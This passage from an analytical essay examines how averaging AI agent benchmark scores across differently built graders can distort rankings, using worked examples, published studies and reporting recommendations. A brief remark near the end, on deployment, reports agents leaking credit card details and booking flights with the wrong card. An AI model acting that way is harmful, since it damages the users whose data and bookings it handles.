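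A tau2-bench average also combines verdicts from different graders. According to *When Should an Agent Refresh?* (2026), the October 2025 release has 114 retail tasks, one fewer than the benchmark's paper lists. The grader checks the database and any required messages on 164 of the 278 tasks, uses assertions alone on 94, and adds action matching on 20. The March 2026 release also uses a judge model to check statements about the conversation on 40 retail tasks. The missing retail task doesn't change the order of X and Y under either average, but differences between graders can change it.

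### Grader error that is the same for every agent

Let *s_b* and *c_b* be the sensitivity and specificity of the grader on benchmark *b*, and suppose they are the same for every agent. Such a grader multiplies every true lead by *s_b* + *c_b* − 1, so if X truly leads Y by *d_b* on this benchmark, the observed lead is (s_b + c_b − 1) · d_b. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, call this a linear filter. With a weight *w_b* for each benchmark, X's lead in the average is

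observed lead = Σ w_b · (s_b + c_b − 1) · d_b

With perfect graders, the gap between two agents' average scores would be Σ w_b · d_b, where w_b is the published weight of benchmark b and d_b is the difference between the agents' true success rates on it. Grader error in effect changes these weights, so a benchmark with a poor grader counts for less in the comparison than its published weight suggests, even if the grader raises every agent's score.

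If X truly leads on every benchmark and every *s_b* + *c_b* exceeds 1, every term in the sum is positive and X stays ahead. A benchmark where *s_b* + *c_b* equals 1 adds nothing to the comparison, and one where it is below 1 counts in favour of the worse agent.

The order can change when each agent leads somewhere. Suppose two benchmarks have equal weight, and the second one's grader misses many failures:

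| | Benchmark 1 | Benchmark 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader's sensitivity | 0.95 | 0.98 | |
| Grader's specificity | 0.98 | 0.80 | |
| X, true success | 60% | 45% | 52.5% |
| Y, true success | 49% | 57% | 53.0% |
| X, observed | 57.8% | 55.1% | 56.5% |
| Y, observed | 47.6% | 64.5% | 56.0% |

The factors are 0.95 + 0.98 − 1 = 0.93 and 0.98 + 0.80 − 1 = 0.78. X's true lead of 11 points on benchmark 1 shrinks to 10.2, while Y's true lead of 12 points on benchmark 2 shrinks to 9.4. The benchmarks were supposed to count equally, but they effectively count 54% and 46%, which is enough to put X ahead.

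Reversals of this kind happen only when the agents' true overall scores are close. With these two graders, the ranking can reverse only if X's lead on benchmark 1 is at least 84% of Y's lead on benchmark 2. If Y leads by 12 points on benchmark 2, the graders can reverse a true overall lead of at most just under one point. This limit rises when the agents have very different strengths or one grader is much worse than the other.

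A grader can also rank agents correctly and still remove most of a benchmark's influence on their order in an average. *Benchmark Factory* (2026), which studies automatically built benchmarks, tried a grader that read only the agents' own accounts of their work. The grader ranked the agents correctly but gave them all scores between 0.90 and 1.00. Including such a benchmark in an average would raise every agent's score and do little to separate them.

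The same problem arises even when graders make no errors. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) notes that a simple average gives more influence to tasks where scores still have room to rise. *Ratings and rankings* (2011) found a similar gap between stated weights and actual influence in university rankings and national indices. By its measure, the gap was 0.63 for the 2009 version of the Human Development Index and 0.02 for the 2010 version. For most of the indices it examined, no choice of weights would have given each component its intended importance.

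Ranking the agents on each benchmark before combining the results avoids hidden weights, as long as grader error is the same for all agents and every *s_b* + *c_b* exceeds 1. *What are the best systems?* (2022) showed that multiplying one task's scores by a constant changes the average score but not the average rank. However, ranks ignore the size of each lead. In the example above, X and Y would tie with one win each, even if Y's lead on benchmark 2 were 40 points.

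### Grader error that differs between agents

Graders often make more mistakes on one agent than on another, as Fiedler's comparison of judge models showed. An agent that actually performs better on every benchmark can then end up with a lower average score.

Suppose X truly succeeds on 50% of tasks on both benchmarks and Y on 45%. Benchmark 1 has a perfect grader. The grader on benchmark 2 passes every successful run, but also passes 5% of X's failures and 25% of Y's. This could happen if X usually fails by stopping early, which the grader detects, while Y often finishes the task but damages a record that no assertion checks.

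| Agent | True success on both | Observed, benchmark 1 | Observed, benchmark 2 | Observed average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 50% | 50% | 50% + 0.05 × 50% = 52.5% | 51.3% |
| Y | 45% | 45% | 45% + 0.25 × 55% = 58.8% | 51.9% |

Y's average score is 0.6 points higher than X's, although X is actually 5 points better on both benchmarks. Grading errors cause this reversal, since X would lead under any weights if the graders were correct. Combining ranks wouldn't reveal the better agent either, because each agent has the higher graded score on one benchmark.

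Real agents' false-pass rates differ less than those in the invented example, where about 5% of X's passes on benchmark 2 are false and 23% of Y's, but the differences can still matter. In *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026) studied the top 30 agents on SWE-bench Verified, using strengthened tests built by Yu and colleagues. Those tests rejected between 10.8% and 23.2% of each agent's passing patches. Chance explains much of that range, but Dong and colleagues estimate that the agents' true rates still vary by about 2 points. Neighbouring agents on the leaderboard are typically only 0.2 to 0.4 points apart.

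Correcting the verdicts reversed the order of 8 of the 18 neighbouring pairs that had not been tied. But removing the same share of passes at random reversed about as many, so these reversals are weak evidence of which agent is better. The effect was clearer at the top, where the group of agents statistically tied with the leader shrank from 23 to 5.

Changing the grader can also change which agent ranks first. Huang analysed AgentRewardBench, a collection of runs from several web benchmarks with verdicts from human experts and automatic graders. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked first by the experts' verdicts, but GPT-4o ranked first by those of a GPT-4o-mini judge. The judge passed 18% of the runs that experts had failed. Because the collection combines several benchmarks, the change in ranking could have come from hidden weights, grading errors that differed between agents, or both.

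Averaging more subjects or trying another judge may not help if the errors are in the same direction. In Fiedler's comparison, Gemma 3's true lead over Qwen 2.5 averages about 2.6 points across mathematics and biology. Averaging the raw verdicts puts Gemma 3 behind by about 8.7 points with Mistral Large as the judge and about 7.7 points with Gemma 4 31B.

### Averaging partial credit with pass rates

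A pass rate is the share of attempts that succeeded, while a mean milestone score includes partial credit. In the kettle example, the mean score was 91% although only 71% of runs got full marks. Averaging a pass rate with a mean milestone score therefore gives a percentage that can't be read as a share of attempts.

Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Messier*, a large collection of published agent results, measured how much the choice matters by rescoring the same runs under three rules:

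| Benchmark | Every check passes | Average share of checks passed | At least half of the checks pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tau2-bench | 80.0% | 89.2% | 98.5% |
| TheAgentCompany | 15.1% | 34.0% | 35.2% |
| HarveyAI-Lab, legal work | 0.2% | 29.3% | 30.3% |

If tau2-bench is graded by the strict rule, its average with HarveyAI-Lab is about 40% when HarveyAI-Lab is also graded strictly and about 55% when HarveyAI-Lab is graded with partial credit, even though the agents did the same things in both cases.

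Partial credit also means something different on each benchmark. HarveyAI-Lab has about 60 checks per task, so half credit means an agent met about 30 requirements. Tau2-bench averages 1.5 checks per task, so half credit can mean the agent changed the database correctly but left out a required fact, or the reverse.

The scoring rule changed the order of the agents very little. On all three benchmarks, rankings under strict scoring and partial credit correlated at 0.975 or higher, though Krsteski and colleagues had only 5 to 18 agents for each. But an average depends on the size of the gaps between agents, not only their order. Under the strict rule, nearly every agent scores close to zero on HarveyAI-Lab, so the benchmark hardly affects a comparison of averages. Partial credit allows much larger gaps, which would give the benchmark more influence.

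Mean score and completion rate can also favour different agents. *Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) reports both for models tested on simulated banking work. On the tasks without a simulated user, Gemini 4 Argon had a higher mean score than Claude Opus 5.5 (51.3% against 43.8%), but Opus completed more of its attempts (42.0% against 38.5%). Gemini earned partial credit on 28 of its 200 attempts, compared with 4 for Opus, and these attempts averaged about 90% of full marks.

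Suppose Opus leads by 5 points on a hypothetical second benchmark that reports a pass rate. Averaging that result with the mean scores puts Gemini ahead by 1.3 points, while averaging it with the completion rates puts Opus ahead by 4.3. The *Bank-World* samples are too small to show which model is better, but one model would still rank first in a published average, and which one would depend on the choice of score.

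Partial credit can also depend more on the judge than completion rate does. On the tasks with a simulated user, Opus had the highest completion rate whether GPT-6.1 Sol or Opus itself was the judge. Opus also had the highest mean score when GPT-6.1 Sol judged, but Gemini led by half a point when Opus judged.

Setting a threshold gives every benchmark the same unit, the share of attempts that reached it. It also gives the grader a sensitivity and a specificity, so the formula for hidden weights applies. But a low threshold can count unfinished work as success, as happened with the 98.5% for tau2-bench.

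A threshold affects a benchmark's score and also how well the benchmark separates agents, which changes its influence on an average. Dong and colleagues tested this on ALE-Bench, a set of 40 programming contests. Contest scores divided the top ten models into three distinguishable groups. When a model had to match the median human to pass, all ten were tied. When it had to match the contest winner, 89% of the models released by the end of 2025 scored zero.

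Scores that are graded differently still mean different things after they are rescaled to the same range. *When Agents Fail* (2026) averages pass rates from four benchmarks with partial credit from two others, after dividing one benchmark's scores by 100. All six then run from 0 to 1, but a score of 0.5 means that half of the attempts passed on some benchmarks and that half of the credit was earned on others. *AgentTime* (2026) is more cautious. It uses each benchmark's own success rule where one exists, doesn't invent a rule for the others, and never shows scores as percentages if their range differs between tasks.

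Pass rates can measure success per task or per attempt. Huang found that tau2-bench scores were 17.7 to 20.4 points higher when an agent needed only one success in four attempts than when each attempt counted separately. Averaging an agent's score under the easier rule with its ordinary pass rate on another benchmark would overstate how often the agent succeeds.

### Why more tasks don't remove grader bias

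Sampling error comes from testing an agent on a limited number of tasks. Adding tasks reduces it but doesn't reduce grader bias, which comes from how the grader judges each run. The European Food Safety Authority's *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies* makes the same distinction for medical data, where a systematic error would remain even in an infinitely large study.

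The example in which the grader was more lenient towards Y shows what this means in practice. X's true lead is 5 points, but the observed lead settles at −0.6 points as the benchmarks grow. If each agent attempts every task once and the results are independent, the typical 95% intervals are:

| Tasks per benchmark | Margin of error | Typical interval for X's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±9.7 points | −10.4 to +9.1 |
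| 1,000 | ±3.1 points | −3.7 to +2.5 |
| 10,000 | ±1.0 points | −1.6 to +0.3 |
| 100,000 | ±0.3 points | −0.9 to −0.3 |

With 100 tasks, the interval includes the true lead of 5 points but is too wide to identify the better agent. With about 300 tasks or more, a typical interval no longer includes the true lead. With 100,000 tasks, the interval excludes zero and Y appears to be better.

Most agent benchmarks are so small that sampling error matters more than grader bias in a close contest. If two agents each attempt tau2-bench's 279 tasks once, with independent results, and each passes about 58%, the margin of error on the difference between them is about 8 points. The 0.3-point lead in the first example would therefore be meaningless under any weighting. On SWE-bench Verified, Dong and colleagues could reliably detect gaps of about 6.3 points, but the largest gap between neighbours in the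 top ten was 1.4 points.

Adding benchmarks to an average can reduce grader bias if their graders err in unrelated directions, because some of the errors then cancel. It won't help if the graders share a weakness. For example, if they all check only the final records, an agent that often skips asking the customer for confirmation will score too high on every benchmark.

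## When a pooled accuracy is defensible and what to report with it

Whether to trust an average over differently graded benchmarks depends on what it is used for. It can be good evidence that a new version of an agent is better than the old one, even if it is a poor estimate of how often the agent will succeed for real customers.

### How published studies combine scores

Recent studies often use one name for scores from different graders, but they don't always average them. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on nine benchmarks of coding, web browsing, science and customer service, in 21,730 runs. It reports every result as "accuracy", whether it comes from tau-bench's database comparison or SWE-bench's unit tests. However, it plots each benchmark separately and summarizes the results by counting benchmarks. For example, Gemini 2.0 Flash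 was among the models with the best accuracy for their cost on seven of the nine.

An average would also have covered different benchmarks for different models. Kapoor and colleagues didn't run Claude Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web, a web browsing benchmark, because they expected the run to cost about $20,000.

*When Agents Fail* comes closer to a pooled accuracy. It compares four harnesses, which are the programs that give a model its prompts and tools and carry out its actions. Other papers call them scaffolds. Each of the study's six benchmarks keeps its official grader:

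| Benchmark | How the grader works | What the score means |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench-45 | Runs the project's tests | Share of attempts that fix the fault and break nothing else |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | Runs a program written for each task | Share of attempts with full credit |
| LOCA-Bench | Compares the final state with an exact target | Share of attempts that match |
| VitaBench | Has a judge model check a list of requirements | Share of attempts that meet every requirement |
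| ClawMark | Has a program inspect the final state | Average partial credit |
| AgentSkillOS | Scores the files the agent produced | Average score out of 100 |

The study's main index, Fit, adjusts these scores before averaging them. For each model and benchmark, it divides a harness's score by the best score that any of the four harnesses achieved:

F = (1/B) × Σ J_b / J*_b

Here *B* is the number of benchmarks, J_b is the harness's score on benchmark *b*, and J*_b is the best harness's score. Attempts that crashed or left nothing to grade count as zero. A harness's overall index is the geometric mean of its Fit across three models, multiplied by 100.

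Fit measures how close a harness comes to the best of the alternatives, not the percentage of tasks it completes. The harness OpenCode came first with a Fit of 87.5, but with the model Kimi K2.7 it succeeded in only 28% to 49% of attempts on the four pass-or-fail benchmarks.

Dividing by the best score removes the error from a grader that misses the same share of every harness's successes and never passes a failure. It doesn't remove the error from false passes. Suppose two harnesses truly succeed on 30% and 60% of tasks, a ratio of 0.50. A grader that passes every success and a fifth of the failures would report 44% and 68%, a ratio of 0.65.

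A single name can also cover several scoring rules within one study. *UniACE* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a "Task Completion Score" that, depending on the type of task, counts only the agent's output, counts only the final state, or multiplies the two. An agent that gives the right answer but damages a record would get zero on a task with both checks and full marks on a task that checks only the output. Benchmarks that need a judge model use Gemini 3 Flash, which is also one of the models under test.

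### Arguments for pooling

All of these benchmarks measure whether the agent did the task, and anyone choosing one model for several kinds of work has to combine the results somehow. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) generally recommend measuring different abilities separately, but they accept that combining several measures of the same concept can be useful when no single measure is adequate.

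A study can also remove differences unrelated to grading. *When Agents Fail* gives every harness the same tasks, tool permissions and resource limits, and runs each task four times. Results collected from separate papers are rarely this well controlled. Kapoor and colleagues found that earlier work had tested four or more of their models with the same harness on only two of their nine benchmarks.

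An improvement is also more convincing when it appears under different graders than when it appears repeatedly under one. If an agent improves only on benchmarks that compare final databases, it may just be changing fewer records. That explanation is less likely if it also does better under unit tests and a judge model. If a new version were no better than the old one, and its score on each of six benchmarks were independently as likely to rise as to fall, there would be a 1 in 64 chance of all six rising.

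OpenCode's first place is evidence of this kind because it holds whichever of the six benchmarks the researchers leave out. The order below it is less certain. Pi CLI is second in four of the six recalculations and Codex CLI in the other two. Without LOCA-Bench, Codex CLI falls from third place to last. The pooled index therefore supports choosing OpenCode as a shared harness for these models, but it doesn't show which harness is second best.

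### Arguments against pooling

Benchmarks that all measure "success" can test very different abilities. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models between 2018 and 2024. Among the papers that defined what they measured, 48% used a contested definition. Of the benchmarks, 61% measured a composite, such as "agentic capabilities", which includes recognizing what the user wants and producing correctly structured output. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

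The percentages are a rough guide, because most of these benchmarks did not test agents and reviewers who assessed the same paper agreed only moderately. But if a single benchmark mixes several abilities, an average of six benchmarks is even harder to interpret.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a way to check whether benchmarks belong together. Scores on benchmarks of the same ability should rise and fall together (convergent validity) and be distinguishable from scores on benchmarks of other abilities (discriminant validity).

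Some of the benchmarks in *When Agents Fail* look doubtful by this standard. These are the success rates of the model MiniMax M3 with two harnesses:

| Harness | SWE-bench-45 | LOCA-Bench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 62.8% | 21.0% | 41.9% |
| Codex CLI | 30.6% | 87.0% | 58.8% |

Codex CLI has the higher average, but OpenCode is the better choice for a team that wants to fix software. LOCA-Bench also has far more influence on the averages than some other benchmarks in the study. With MiniMax, the best and worst of the four harnesses are 74 points apart on LOCA-Bench and only 6 points apart on VitaBench. Differences in difficulty, grader error and units also change how much each benchmark influences the average.

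A comparison can be unfair even when every model uses the same harness, because a harness can suit one model better than another. *UniACE* ran models from earlier papers in a new shared harness. On tau-bench's retail tasks, GPT-4o fell from 61.2% to 28.7%, while the older GPT-3.5 Turbo rose from 20.0% to 55.7%. *UniACE* suggests that GPT-4o's longer replies delayed its tool calls or broke the required format. If so, the new ranking shows how well each model worked with this harness rather than which model is better at customer service.

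A general harness can also make agents perform worse. Kapoor and colleagues compared their general harness with harnesses built for particular benchmarks. The specialized harness did better in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce scientific results, and in 11 of 12 on a small version of SWE-bench Verified.

### Comparing two versions of one agent

Pooling is easiest to defend when two versions of an agent attempt the same tasks with the same graders. A wrong reference that causes both to fail doesn't affect the difference between their accuracies, and both face the same hard tasks.

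The comparison should use paired differences, which means comparing the two results on each task. If the new version passes *b* tasks that the old one failed, and fails *c* tasks that the old one passed, its gain over *n* tasks is

gain = (b − c) / n

If the new version passes b tasks that the old one failed and fails c tasks that the old one passed, out of n tasks, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is approximately √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n. Suppose the old version passes 162 of tau2-bench's 279 tasks and the new one passes 180, with b = 30 and c = 12. The improvement is 18/279, or 6.5 percentage points, with a 95% margin of about 4.5 points. Treating the two sets of results as independent would give a margin of about 8.1 points, and the improvement could be chance. Pairing gives a smaller margin because it removes the variation from tasks that both versions passed or both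 failed.

A paired gain can still come from a gap in what the grader checks. If the new version of the agent stops asking customers for confirmation, it may finish more tasks before the conversation ends, and a database comparison won't detect the missing step. Someone should therefore read a sample of the runs whose results changed.

When the benchmarks use different units, researchers can count how often the score rose. Kapoor and colleagues compared lower and higher reasoning effort in 36 combinations of model, harness and benchmark. In 21 of them, higher effort gave the same or lower accuracy. This is good evidence that extra reasoning doesn't reliably help, at least for those 2025 models. The count doesn't show the average effect, because a few large gains could outweigh many small losses.

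### Ranking different agents

Ranking different agents by pooled accuracy needs more support, because a grader may be more lenient towards one of them and the agents may be better at different tasks. A lead in pooled accuracy is convincing if it holds under several reasonable weightings, doesn't depend on one benchmark, and is larger than the likely difference in grader error between the agents.

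Confidence intervals cover only part of this uncertainty. In *When Agents Fail*, Pi CLI leads Codex CLI by 3.5 points on the overall index, with an interval from −0.3 to 7.1. That interval accounts for the choice of tasks within these six benchmarks, but not for the choice of benchmarks or any grader bias.

### Estimating success in deployment

A pooled accuracy is least useful for predicting how often an agent will succeed in a company's own service. Microsoft's leaderboard for ThinkingBox shows how much an average can hide. It gives two models almost the same success rate over 507 tasks, each of which they attempted 20 times:

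| Result | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi-K2.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 37.9% | 37.7% |
| Retail | 74.9% | 53.7% |
| Auto insurance | 14.7% | 24.5% |
| Travel | 28.9% | 39.5% |
| Online banking | 38.0% | 33.7% |
| Consulting | 34.2% | 37.3% |
| Tasks passed at least once in 20 attempts (pass@20) | 70.0% | 84.2% |
| Tasks passed in all 20 attempts (pass^20) | 13.8% | 3.2% |

Nearly all of these tasks use the same grading method, so the differences don't come from mixing grading methods. The average combines different kinds of work. It is also the same whether an agent passes each of two tasks half the time or always passes one and always fails the other.

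A company can deal with the first problem by weighting each domain by its share of the company's requests. If 80% of requests resemble the retail tasks and 20% the insurance tasks, Opus's expected success rate is 0.8 × 74.9 + 0.2 × 14.7, or about 63%, and Kimi's is about 48%. If half resemble the travel tasks and half the consulting tasks, the rates are about 32% for Opus and 38% for Kimi.

Reliability matters separately from accuracy. Opus passed 70 tasks every time and failed 152 every time, while Kimi passed 16 every time and failed 80 every time. Kimi could be the better choice if someone can recognize a good result and a failed attempt does no damage, as when an agent drafts a document. Opus's repeatable successes are worth more for changes to customers' bookings, though its pass^20 of 13.8% is still low for an unsupervised service.

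Weighting the domains doesn't account for harmful failures either. Kapoor and colleagues note that web benchmarks give the same zero to an agent that declines to answer and one that leaks the user's credit card details. They also found agents booking flights with the wrong card in run logs. A company needs to know how often such failures occur, and it needs an expert audit to know how many of the reported successes are real. Its harness and customers will also differ from the benchmark's, so the final estimate should come from a trial on its own requests.

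### Alternatives to a single average

Several other methods avoid some of the problems of an average, but each has its own assumptions:

| Method | What it assumes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Separate scores, with each grader named | Each grader is accurate enough for its own benchmark | An overall ranking |
| Paired differences | Both agents attempted the same tasks, and the grader errs about equally often on each | How often either agent succeeds |
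| Win rates | Each grader puts the agents in the right order, and every benchmark deserves the chosen weight | The size of each lead |
| Item-response model | One scale of ability describes performance on all the tasks | Differences between an agent's strengths |
| Regrading every run by one rule | The rule suits every task, and the new grader applies it accurately | Faults that only the original graders could detect |

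Separate scores should be the default, because readers can combine them with weights that suit their own work, but they can't recover the separate scores from an average.

*When Agents Fail* also reports win rates. For each model and benchmark, a harness gets 1 point for every other harness it beats and half a point for a tie. OpenCode's win rate was 72%. Win rates don't require a common unit, but they can give tiny leads too much weight. On ClawMark with Kimi K2.7, Codex CLI gets a full point for beating Pi CLI by 11.96 to 11.93, the same as OpenCode gets for beating Codex CLI by 58 points.

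### Item-response models

An item-response model estimates the ability of each agent and the difficulty of each task from the individual results. The simplest version, the Rasch model, is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

where θ is the agent's ability and β is the task's difficulty. If the two are equal, the agent has a 50% chance of success. If its ability is 1 higher than the difficulty, the chance is 73%.

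The model doesn't change the ranking when every agent has attempted every task the same number of times. The security benchmark *CWE-bench* (2026) has such results for 250 tasks, and the fitted abilities put the agents in the same order as their success rates. The model also placed agents and tasks on a common scale, and it predicted that the strongest agent would fail 66 of the tasks more than half of the time.

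Item-response models are more useful when agents have attempted different tasks, because they can allow for an agent that skipped the hard ones. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, use this approach to combine four coding benchmarks that have few agents in common. They give the language model and the harness separate abilities and add them together:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_model + θ_harness − β))

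The same language models and harnesses often appear on several leaderboards in different combinations, so they link benchmarks that share no complete agent.

The addition assumes that a better model is better in every harness, which isn't always true. On SWE-bench-45, *When Agents Fail* found that MiniMax M3 beat DeepSeek V4 Flash by 62.8% to 32.2% with OpenCode but trailed it by 30.6% to 36.1% with Codex CLI. The Codex CLI gap is small for 45 tasks, but the change from a 31-point lead to a 6-point deficit is large. The formula can still predict well on average while being wrong about particular combinations of model and harness.

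The model also cannot separate a hard task from a badly graded one. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) notes that the estimated difficulty may include the strictness of the grader, whether the task is possible, and random noise. A wrong reference that fails every agent has little effect on the ranking, but a grader that is more lenient towards one agent will inflate the model's estimate of that agent's ability.

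The standard model also needs a pass or a fail for each task, so partial credit requires a threshold. Ge and colleagues had to set a similar threshold for Terminal-Bench 2.0, where agents attempt each task several times. They counted a task as solved if at least half the attempts passed.

Researchers who want to try such a model on customer service tasks can start with Stanford AIMS Lab's tau2-bench data, which include task-level results for 31 agents.

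### Regrading by one rule

*Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* grades tasks from tau2-bench and ToolSandbox the same way. It rewrites the goals as short statements, such as "Agent should enable Wifi", and uses GPT-4.1 to check each statement against the log of the run. It repeats the check several times and takes the majority verdict. Each run's score is then the share of statements judged true, so both benchmarks use the same unit.

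A common unit doesn't guarantee equal accuracy. The judge can't inspect the database, so it may miss a change that isn't visible in the log. The researchers also left out ToolSandbox's forbidden events, so some harmful actions go unpenalized. Scoring by the share of statements satisfied has the same weaknesses as other partial credit.

Some rankings changed with the new method. With the original milestones, GPT-4o mini scored 0.90 on 37 ToolSandbox scenarios and Mistral Nemo scored 0.87, counting the best of eight attempts. With the new method and a simulated user who lacked expertise, Mistral Nemo completed 34 scenarios at least once and GPT-4o mini completed 31. A difference of three scenarios could be due to chance, and the simulated user had changed as well as the grader.

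To isolate the effect of grading, researchers should apply both rules to the same saved runs. If an agent leads under both, the lead is unlikely to come from the choice of rule. If the order changes, experts should read the runs that the two rules score differently.

### What to report

Anyone who publishes a pooled accuracy should report the following with it:

- **Separate results:** the score on each benchmark and domain, with the benchmark's version, the number of tasks and any results that are missing.
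- **Graders:** how each one decides success, including the name of any judge model and whether it also judged its own runs.
- **Units:** whether each score is a share of attempts, a share of tasks solved at least once, or partial credit, and any threshold used to convert it.
- **Weights:** the reason for them, and whether the ranking changes when tasks count equally, when benchmarks count equally, or when one benchmark is left out.
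- **Conditions:** the harness, the simulated user, the resource limits and the treatment of crashed attempts.
- **Uncertainty and reliability:** the number of attempts per task, a confidence interval, pass^k with its value of *k*, and paired differences when comparing agents.
- **Grader error:** the rates of false passes and false failures in a sample that experts reviewed, for each agent if possible.
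- **Harmful failures:** how often the agent caused damage, separately from how often it failed harmlessly.
- **Intended use:** whether the figure is meant to compare versions, rank agents or predict success in a particular service.
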